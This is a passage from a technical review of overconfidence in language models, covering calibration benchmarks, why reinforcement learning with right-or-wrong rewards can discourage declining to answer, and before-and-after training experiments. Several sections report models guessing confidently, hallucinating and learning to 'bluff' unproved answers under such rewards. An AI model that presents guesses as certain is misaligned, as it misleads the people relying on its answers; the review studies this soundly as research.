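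Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, had enough data to separate the two explanations. They compared 95 groups of participants who had answered selected questions with 35 who had answered randomly drawn ones. Average confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. Among hard sets with 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 percentage points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is equal, but it doesn't account for all of the overconfidence on hard questions.

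Juslin and colleagues also found that the usual way of measuring the hard-easy effect exaggerates it. The overconfidence score is confidence minus accuracy, so chance errors in measuring accuracy affect both the score and how hard the test seems. For example, if people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, those who happen to score 70% will seem 5 points overconfident on a hard test, and those who score 80% will seem 5 points underconfident on an easy one. The limits of the confidence scale add to the exaggeration. When the scale runs from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the questions right can't appear underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't appear overconfident.

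In data from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, the rise was 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 2.7, so the remaining effect could be zero or still substantial. They warn that each correction rests on assumptions and that errors in the corrections may add up.

According to *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), people overestimate their scores on difficult tasks but also mistakenly believe they did worse than others. A general tendency towards self-flattery is a poor explanation for this combination. Both errors make sense if people know little about how hard a test was, and so guess that their own score was close to a typical one and that everyone else's scores were even closer.

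Studies of language models can run into the same problems. If a benchmark's makers discarded every question that current models answered correctly, this selection would make models look overconfident, as it does with quiz contestants. Researchers who match mathematical and medical questions for difficulty should also estimate difficulty from different answers than the ones they use to measure overconfidence, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers don't affect both estimates.

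Overconfidence on easy questions is more informative than overconfidence on hard ones, because the low difficulty, noise and the ends of the confidence scale all tend to produce underconfidence on easy questions. Juslin and colleagues found no study with randomly drawn questions and accuracy above 75% that showed significant overconfidence.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Ordinary chat models show the effect strongly. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on physics, chemistry and biology questions from high-school to expert level. GPT-4o answered 95% of the high-school biology questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3 points, and 35% of the expert chemistry questions, with an ECE of 49 points. The other two models' stated confidence hardly varied with accuracy. All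 three models responded less to difficulty than people do.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They tested five models that developers market as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six that they classed as chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). All eleven received the same prompts, which asked for a probability and, on five of the six question sets, for brief reasoning first.

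Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points. These averages depend on how much weight each question set gets. With equal weights, the results come to about 80% and 73%. The differences between the sets are much larger than the overall figure:

| Question set | Accuracy, reasoning | Overconfidence, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | Overconfidence, chat |
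|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 97% | −6 | 95% | −4 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 97% | −13 | 92% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 85% | +8 | 80% | +12 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75% | +11 | 45% | +37 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 54% | −1 | 53% | +14 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 52% | +14 | 52% | +19 |

In HaluEval, unlike the rest, the models received finished answers, about half of which were true, and gave the probability that each was correct. Overconfidence there means rating too many of them as likely to be correct.

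Both kinds of model were underconfident on the two easiest sets, and the chat models were most overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they did worst. BoolQ doesn't fit the pattern. The reasoning models got 85% of its two-choice questions right, well above the level at which people usually become underconfident, yet their average confidence was 93%. Difficulty can't explain this overconfidence, but misleading questions might. RLVR is an unlikely cause, since the chat models were more overconfident on the same questions.

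### Varying difficulty without changing the subject

These question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model guesses the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and states how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age and the permitted error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A larger permitted error makes the question easier without changing its subject.

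No individual deaths are needed to score the answers. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age $k$ for a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the true probability of being within $r$ years is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that this person lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess. Neither number depends on a sample of right and wrong answers, so the lucky and unlucky scores that exaggerate the effect in human studies play no part here.

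On the hardest level, where the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was only 9.6%. On the easiest, which allowed 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose by 46 points, a little more than half the 82-point rise in the true probability. The model in the worked example showed a similar pattern.

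That average combines two very different groups.

| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The hard-easy slope is the rise in overconfidence for each unit of difficulty. At a slope of 0, overconfidence would be the same at every difficulty level. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible, a slope of 1 would mean that confidence didn't respond to difficulty, and the model in the worked example would have a slope of 0.5. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with the permitted error.

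These results count against a simple form of the hypothesis, in which RLVR makes models about equally sure of everything. A stranger's age at death is uncertain, and a model cannot derive a single answer. If reasoning training had weakened the link between confidence and difficulty, the reasoning models' slope should have been steeper than the chat models', but it was less than a quarter as steep. Accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the two groups' guesses were almost equally good.

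The comparison is still a weak test of RLVR itself, because the models come from five companies and differ in size, age and every stage of training. The chat and reasoning labels are also loose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, got 96.5% of the logic puzzles right, while Claude Sonnet 3.7, classed as a reasoning model, got 41.9%. However, moving Flash into the reasoning group would make little difference. The two groups' average ECEs on LifeEval would be 0.048 and 0.161.

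Memorization is a more serious problem, because life tables are public and widely reproduced. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs that they had memorized specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence in 71.5% of R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's, but in only 0.7% of V3's. A model that has memorized the table can calculate the probability, a skill that RLVR trains. Good calibration on LifeEval may therefore be weak evidence of good calibration on policy questions, for which no such table exists.

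Memory doesn't seem to explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of memory in one of 751 answers. On the 692 questions with no such evidence, it had an ECE of 0.037 and a slope of 0.177, almost the same as on the full set. However, this check can only detect knowledge that a model wrote down.

LifeEval also makes difficulty unusually easy to see, since each question states how large an error is allowed. Most questions don't show how hard they are. The same Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident on the logic puzzles but got 42% right. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, found that models could recognise the hardest tasks as hard, but below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded.

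The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. Both got between 94% and 95% of the reading questions right, but R1, the reasoning model, had an average confidence of 87%, compared with 73% for V3. The hypothesis predicts this kind of rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy. The rise improved calibration only because V3 was so underconfident. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, was less confident than GPT-4o on all six question sets, even though it was more accurate on four of them and almost equally accurate on LifeEval.

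## Why a reward for correct answers could cause overconfidence

DeepSeek's R1 was more confident than V3 on easy reading questions without being more accurate. Researchers have proposed several ways a reward for correct answers could raise confidence without raising accuracy, though their proposals concern different measures of confidence. Most of the theory is about mathematics, and whether it extends to medicine or policy is a separate question.

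### Stated confidence has no effect on the reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a reward scheme by two functions of confidence. Call the reward $f(q)$ for a right answer stated with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q).$$

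RLVR sets the reward to $f = 1$ for a correct answer and $g = 0$ for a wrong one, so the expected reward is $p$ whatever the model's confidence $q$. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in the objective penalizes confident errors.

Nothing in it directly pushes confidence up either. GRPO can seem to do so, because it gives every token of a response the same advantage, the weight that decides how much more or less likely training makes that response. A "95%" at the end of a right answer is therefore reinforced along with the answer. But once the model has written its answer, the reward is settled, and "60%" would have received the same reinforcement. Averaged over the numbers $s$ that the model might write after the text $h$, an advantage $A$ has no effect on the number:

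$$\sum_s \pi(s \mid h)\,A\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid h) = A\,\nabla \sum_s \pi(s \mid h) = 0.$$

Rewarding correct answers can still change the model's stated confidence as a side effect, since the same parameters produce both. The reward acts more directly on doubts the model writes before its answer, because they can affect whether the answer is right. Training makes phrases like "let me check that" more common if they tend to lead to right answers, and makes doubts rarer if they tend to make the model abandon right answers.

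The missing penalty therefore better explains why overconfidence persists through RLVR than why it would grow. Fan and colleagues found that even before training, stated confidence clustered on a few values, which were the same for right and wrong answers.

### Credit for guessing but not for declining

The reward does discourage one expression of uncertainty, declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech compare language models to students who guess in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The variation was a sign of uncertainty, but none of the replies expressed any.

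The later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), proves that declining to answer is never the best policy under right-or-wrong grading. If there are finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, at least one has a positive chance of being right. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while declining always scores 0. The proof also covers RLVR, which uses the same grading.

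Their comparison of two OpenAI reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows what such grading favours:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite making almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks like this, because developers use benchmark scores to choose their data and methods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gives even slight credit for expressing uncertainty. The table also shows that one reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, declined most of the questions, so other parts of training can outweigh the incentive to guess.

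A model can answer every question, even by guessing, without being overconfident. It is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that guesses marked "20% sure" are right 20% of the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence.

They did find overconfidence in another experiment, which needed no stated probabilities. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and a right one earns 1, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds

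$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

One experiment gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 an equivalent rule in the prompt, including how much credit they would earn by declining to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by always declining. With a penalty of 3, the rule favoured answering only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers the models chose to give were right. The experiment did not test versions of these models from before RLVR, so it can't show where this overconfidence came from.

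Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that training a model without any credit for declining teaches it to answer questions on every subject, including those the training never covered. The main evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Afterwards the model more often tried to use software tools that it didn't have, even though the training had involved no tools. But Yin and colleagues saw the same kind of effect when they prompted a model to reason without training it, so the reward cannot be the whole explanation.

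Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a more exact account of how a habit could spread. They trained small models to choose between an attempt that earns a reward of $r$ if a checker accepts it and a safe option, such as "I don't know", that always earns $b$. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, attempting has the higher expected reward when $pr > b$. They tested this rule in seven setups, including grade-school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". No run with $pr > b$ ended with the model giving up on attempts. Ordinary RLVR gives no reward for "I don't know", so attempting an answer has the higher expected reward however small $p$ is.

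Now let $x_j$ be the log-odds that the model chooses one option over the other on question $j$. Training on other questions $i$ changes it by about

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\langle \nabla x_i, \nabla x_j \rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_i$ is how strongly the results on question $i$ favour that option. The angle brackets measure how much a parameter change that raises $x_i$ also raises $x_j$. Question $j$ need not be in the training data, so training on algebra could make "I don't know" rarer in medicine if the same parameters control declining to answer in both.

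In one of their experiments, this kind of spillover was large. Two models had to judge whether programs were correct or buggy, and to support each "buggy" verdict with an input on which the program failed. When the reward for a valid failing input was three times the break-even amount, the models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct. But the correct and buggy programs were part of the same task. Algebra and medicine may have much less in common, and Bottman and Oblomkov did not measure spillover between them.

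### Sharpening towards one answer

RLVR also changes how often a model gives each answer. For a group of $G$ answers to one question, GRPO computes each answer's advantage from its reward $r_i$, the group's mean reward $m$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i - m)^2.$$

Suppose a model answers a hard problem eight times and gets it right once, by luck. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The lucky answer therefore has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers has an advantage of −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The next update makes the lucky response much more likely, including whatever unsound step produced it.

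On a problem with a fixed answer, the result is usually harmless. The model gives the right answer more often, so agreement between repeated samples and accuracy rise together. Overconfidence appears when the model can't tell which answer is right. Imagine a large set of yes-or-no questions that all look alike to it, and suppose "yes" is right for 60% of them. If the model says "yes" with probability $q$, its expected accuracy is

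$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy under RLVR is to say "yes" every time. Twenty samples would then agree completely, for a confidence of 100%, but only 60% of the answers would be right. A model that said "yes" 60% of the time would be right only 52% of the time, but its agreement would match its accuracy on both answers.

Pretraining, by contrast, discourages overconfidence. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. In this example the loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, and Kalai and colleagues cite theory and measurements indicating that pretraining tends to produce this kind of calibration. RLVR instead scores the model's sampling probabilities by their absolute difference from the outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. *Reaching Beyond the Mode (2026)* also notes that maximizing expected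 reward can leave most of a model's probability on a single output.

This argument does not depend on exact feedback. It applies equally to rewarding correct predictions about elections and clinical trials, which would probably harm calibration more than algebra would, because the model could never learn to get them all right. But the argument is about agreement between samples, and a model that gives the same answer in nearly every sample could still state 60% confidence in it. The argument also does not show that sharpening in mathematics carries over to medicine.

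Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim. Their Proposition 4.1 says that, without a term that encourages variety, any policy with the highest possible accuracy gives probability 1 to a single correct response. Accuracy on question $x$ is the total probability of the correct responses $\mathcal{Y}^+$:

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x).$$

If there are three correct responses, a policy that gives each with probability one third has $J = 1$, and so does a policy that always gives the first. Both are optimal, so the proposition as stated is false. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that every mixture of correct responses is optimal, and it gets a single response only by limiting the policies to the corners of the set, where each policy always gives the same response. A policy that maximizes this reward can therefore collapse onto one response but need not.

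Training can still narrow the model's choices on the way to the optimum. In a simple model where each response has its own adjustable score, the gradient for response $y$ is $\pi_y(R_y - J)$, where $R_y$ is 1 if the response is right and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is the expected reward. Suppose two correct responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong responses make up the other 0.5. The gradients for the correct responses are 0.20 and 0.05, so the more common one's score rises faster. The narrowing stops when no wrong responses are left, and both correct ones can remain at that point.

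A model that collapsed onto one correct response wouldn't be overconfident, since it would be right every time. Researchers often track collapse through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a fall in entropy can mean that the model has lost errors, redundant wording or useful alternative solutions, and the overall figure does not show which.

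Ma and colleagues use continuity to explain how certainty on training problems could lead to overconfident errors elsewhere. A network's output probabilities change smoothly with its input, so a model that is almost certain on one problem will be almost certain on very similar inputs, even if a small change makes its answer wrong. If someone alters one number in a competition problem, for example, the model may confidently repeat the old solution. This is a plausible account of errors on near copies, but it doesn't show that certainty on a geometry problem would extend to something as different as a question about a rent cap. Smoothness also holds for models trained in other ways, so it can't by itself explain why RLVR would be worse.

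### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traced one kind of overconfidence to the $\sigma$ in the GRPO formula. The models predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and the outcomes were random, so identical cases could turn out differently. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

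Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%. Half of the predictions in a group are 70% and half are 90%, and the algorithm scores them all against the same outcome. The table shows what happens to the 90% prediction.

| Advantage of predicting 90% | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
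| The same, divided by $\sigma$ | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the 90% prediction does worse on average because its occasional losses are large. The division makes each loss the same size as each gain, so only their frequency matters, and the 90% prediction does better. In a group split between 90% and 99%, the 99% prediction would do better for the same reason.

Real groups contain more than two different predictions, and Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation for them. For a prediction $q$ of an event with true probability $p$, the average advantage is about

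$$\frac{p\,[r(q,1) - \mu_1]}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,[r(q,0) - \mu_0]}{\sigma_0},$$

where $r(q,1)$ and $r(q,0)$ are the rewards if the event does or doesn't happen, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in each case. Once the predictions gather above 50%, their rewards differ more when the event fails to happen, so $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$. Dividing by it shrinks the penalty for having been too confident. As the model grows more overconfident, the distortion increases, which makes the model more overconfident still.

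The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model trained with GRPO predicted a 1% chance of "yes" for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it, which gave an ECE of 0.239. Removing the division by $\sigma$ reduced the ECE to 0.002.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from CRISPR experiments, in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes in cells. The model predicted whether a given gene would have a strong effect on a given cell characteristic. Its ECE on new genes was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it did not, while accuracy hardly changed (67% and 68%). PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms without this division, also gave well-calibrated models. The 0.292 figure comes from late in training, after the model's reward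 on validation questions had started to fall, so a developer who stopped earlier might have seen less overconfidence.

These results concern training on random outcomes and don't carry over to ordinary RLVR on mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer and the reward doesn't depend on a stated probability. Dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it changes how much each question counts but cannot give a wrong answer a higher advantage than a right one. The factor is 3.0 for a group of eight answers with one correct, and 2.0 for a group with half correct.

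The bias matters more when developers are trying to fix overconfidence. If they train a model on past forecasting questions with a proper scoring rule, the standard form of GRPO could itself cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that a reward based on the Brier score distorts the advantages in a similar way, but they did not train a model with that reward.

### A final token that repeats the conclusion

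Token probabilities can also be overconfident for a separate reason, because the answer token tends to copy a conclusion that the chain of thought has already reached. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three released Qwen3 models before training them further. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and from a content-moderation set in which the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and the question set, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

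To test the copying explanation, the researchers swapped the reasoning. If a model had labelled a prompt "safe", for example, they replaced its chain of thought with one from a different prompt that it had labelled "unsafe". Then they let the model answer again. The answer changed to match the borrowed reasoning in 92 to 100% of cases, and the answer token again had a probability close to 1.

Yaldiz and colleagues infer that RLVR can't improve this kind of confidence, because it can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of them have a moderate token probability. That is right, but plain RLVR wouldn't have favored such responses even if they were common, since a right answer earns a reward of 1 at any token probability. The near-certainty was also present before their RLVR began, so their RLVR didn't create it. Qwen's developers had already taught these models to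 reason, and that earlier training may have contributed. All the borrowed reasoning led to a definite answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the token's probability would fall if the chain of thought ended undecided.

Of the proposed causes, this one most clearly applies beyond mathematics. It should affect any question where a model reasons to a short answer and then writes it down, in medicine as much as in algebra. But it affects only the token probability, not stated confidence or the agreement between samples.

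### Exact feedback or missing credit for uncertainty

A model can express uncertainty by stating lower confidence, declining to answer or varying its answers between attempts. Plain RLVR gives no credit for any of these, whether the answer key contains solutions to equations or election results. The incentives to guess and to sharpen therefore come from a reward that omits confidence and don't depend on how exact the feedback is. The overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found has another source, since their reward did include confidence and their outcomes were random. Copying conclusions into a final token doesn't depend on exact feedback either.

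Exact feedback may even discourage bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from a set of rules. An unproved "yes" always earned a fixed reward, while "no" could earn more but required a justification. In some runs, a checker rewarded "no" only if the justification was valid. In others, "no" was rewarded at random, at a rate that matched the model's initial success. When the rewards slightly favoured the unproved "yes", all four runs with the checker first moved towards bluffing and then recovered, with the model correctly answering "no" on 68 to 85% of the puzzles where it applied. All four runs with random rewards ended in bluffing. With the checker, better justifications earned more, and the model's justifications improved. The experiment measured choices rather than probabilities, but the two versions differed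 only in whether the reward for "no" depended on the justification.

Exact feedback could still cause overconfidence. Every problem in a typical mathematics set has an answer, so twenty identical answers are a good result once the model can solve the problem. A model that learned to settle on one answer could do the same when predicting an election. The theory above doesn't establish that it would, because that depends on how similarly the network processes the two kinds of question.

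Adding unanswerable questions to the training set would not correct this overconfidence on its own. When only correct answers earn a reward, every response to an unanswerable question earns 0, including "I don't know", so the question provides no training signal.

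## Training experiments that measure confidence before and after reinforcement learning

The direct way to find out how reinforcement learning affects a model's confidence is to measure that confidence before and after training. Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Yaldiz and colleagues did this. Each group also tested a remedy for miscalibration, but their plain RLVR runs show the effect of ordinary training. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) gave one model three kinds of training on the same data. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's confidence from just before it starts reasoning to the end of its answer.

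| Experiment | Starting model | Training data | Measure of confidence | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | 15,000 mathematics problems, or 20,000 HotpotQA questions | Stated | Mathematics, trivia, science, common sense |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | Mathematics | Token probability; stated | Mathematics |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 500 examples of common-sense questions or content moderation | Probability of the answer token | The same tasks, and a second question set for each |
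| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 35,000 examples from seven tasks | Probability of the chosen label, or of "Yes" when asked if its answer is correct | The same seven tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | Concentration of token probabilities | Mathematics |

These models are much smaller than the ones most people use. The experimenters also repeated the testing more than the training. Ma and colleagues sampled answers to the smaller tests four times, and Damani and colleagues' margins of error measure variation due to the choice of test questions, but neither measures how much a second training run would differ from the first.

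Most of the results are ECEs, which depend on accuracy as well as confidence. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE:

$$\bar c \le \bar y + \text{ECE}.$$

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin. Most of these models came close to that, so accuracy plus ECE is a fair estimate of their average confidence. This estimate helps show whether a change in ECE came from confidence or from accuracy.

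### Confidence on the trained tasks

Damani and colleagues trained two copies of their base model with the plain reward of 1 or 0, one on mathematics and the other on HotpotQA. They made HotpotQA harder by removing both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the training questions, and one of the two from another third.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
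| Mathematics | Mathematics (3 sets) | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 95% → 99% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects (5 sets) | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 93% → 102% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects (6 sets) | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |

On the trained tasks, stated confidence rose by about 4 points in mathematics and 7 on HotpotQA, while accuracy rose by 17 and 23. Overconfidence therefore fell. But AUROC also fell, from 0.56 to 0.47 in mathematics and from 0.54 to 0.50 on HotpotQA, so the trained models' confidence did not help identify wrong answers.

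Yaldiz and colleagues found the same pattern in answer-token probabilities. The table averages their results over the three model sizes and compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the correct answers.

| Test set | Before: accuracy, ECE | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained) | 75.0%, 0.23 | 79.8%, 0.19 | 76.3%, 0.07 |
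| OpenBookQA | 86.3%, 0.12 | 91.1%, 0.08 | 86.9%, 0.05 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained) | 79.4%, 0.19 | 88.5%, 0.11 | 86.5%, 0.04 |
| XSTest | 79.8%, 0.19 | 84.6%, 0.15 | 83.0%, 0.09 |

GRPO lowered ECE for every model on every test set. As with the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, almost all of the improvement came from accuracy, since accuracy plus ECE rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered confidence itself, but those models also answered without reasoning first. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on the test set, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

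Ma and colleagues report the steepest rise in confidence. During GRPO training on mathematics, their model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These figures are hard to reconcile with their main results. After training, the model got 42.5% of the same problems right, and its ECE was 0.370 when confidence was measured by token probability, so its average confidence by that measure can't have been above 80%. Its average stated confidence can't have been above 92%. The figures for the rise must have been calculated differently from the main results, and they are weak evidence of how far confidence rose.

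Their averages over five sets of competition mathematics are more informative.

| Measure | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues introduced positive calibration error, the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, because better accuracy alone can lower ECE. Positive calibration error rose for token probability, which they take as evidence that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, but it fell for stated confidence. The token-probability figure of 0.362 is also puzzling because it is larger than the total ECE of 0.248, of which it should be a part. Perhaps they averaged only over the answers in overconfident bins. In that case the figure could rise even as the number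 of overconfident answers fell.

The decline in AUROC is easier to interpret. By both measures, training made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. ECE fell in most of the other runs too. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, it fell in nine of ten combinations of model and mathematics test. After training on code, it fell on both versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083, on an easier set.

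### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. In DPO, the rejected answer was a wrong label or, for open questions, an empty response.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
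|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

They conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Their results don't support this for GRPO, which lowered ECE on all seven tasks and left AUROC almost unchanged, though DPO did lower AUROC. Supervised fine-tuning calibrated the model far better than GRPO or DPO, with slightly higher accuracy.

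This comparison is cleaner than the one by Yaldiz and colleagues because all three methods used the same questions, including some on which the model judged its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No", while GRPO rewarded it for correct verdicts. That reward favours always giving the more likely verdict, as the sharpening argument predicts.

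The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, look very much like that policy. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into tenths. These are the middle five:

| Tenth of answers, from lowest confidence | Before: right, confidence | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 24%, 23% | 17%, 0% | 15%, 23% |
| Fourth | 34%, 98% | 30%, 0% | 23%, 31% |
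| Fifth | 45%, 100% | 44%, 1% | 44%, 46% |
| Sixth | 59%, 100% | 67%, 96% | 64%, 64% |
| Seventh | 74%, 100% | 79%, 100% | 81%, 78% |

Before GRPO, the model was almost certain of answers that had only a one-in-three chance of being right. Afterward, its confidence was about 0% for answers that were more likely wrong than right and about 100% for answers that were more likely right than wrong. It still almost never expressed intermediate confidence, but its average confidence fell from 72% to 50% while accuracy stayed at 54%, so it went from 18 points overconfident to about 5 points underconfident. Reinforcement learning can therefore lower a model's confidence when the reward depends on the model's judgment of its own answer, even if that reward is only 1 or 0.

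Qwen's developers had already trained the model with reinforcement learning (GRPO), so the "before" row describes a model between two rounds of it. Some of the initial overconfidence could come from the first round.

In most of these experiments, confidence rose a little on average and accuracy rose more. This is the opposite of Claim 1, that RLVR raises confidence relative to accuracy on the tasks it trains. Most of the models started above 90% confidence, so they had little room to become more confident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that RLVR would make even a well-calibrated model overconfident, because each reward for a right answer given with 70% probability would push that probability higher. They leave testing this to future work.

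### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A model's overall confidence can stay the same while its relation to right and wrong answers changes. Li and colleagues studied this relation in four versions of one model. The first had no further training. The second received supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, the third received GRPO, and the fourth received on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the teacher supplies target probabilities for every token.

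Their measure of confidence at a given point in the text is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ likeliest next tokens:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v} \log p(v).$$

The measure is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the log probabilities of the other tokens are then very negative. It is 0.69 for two tokens at 50% each and 2.31 for two tokens at 99% and 1%. It can only be used to rank problems or solutions, and it can't be over- or underconfident because it isn't a probability.

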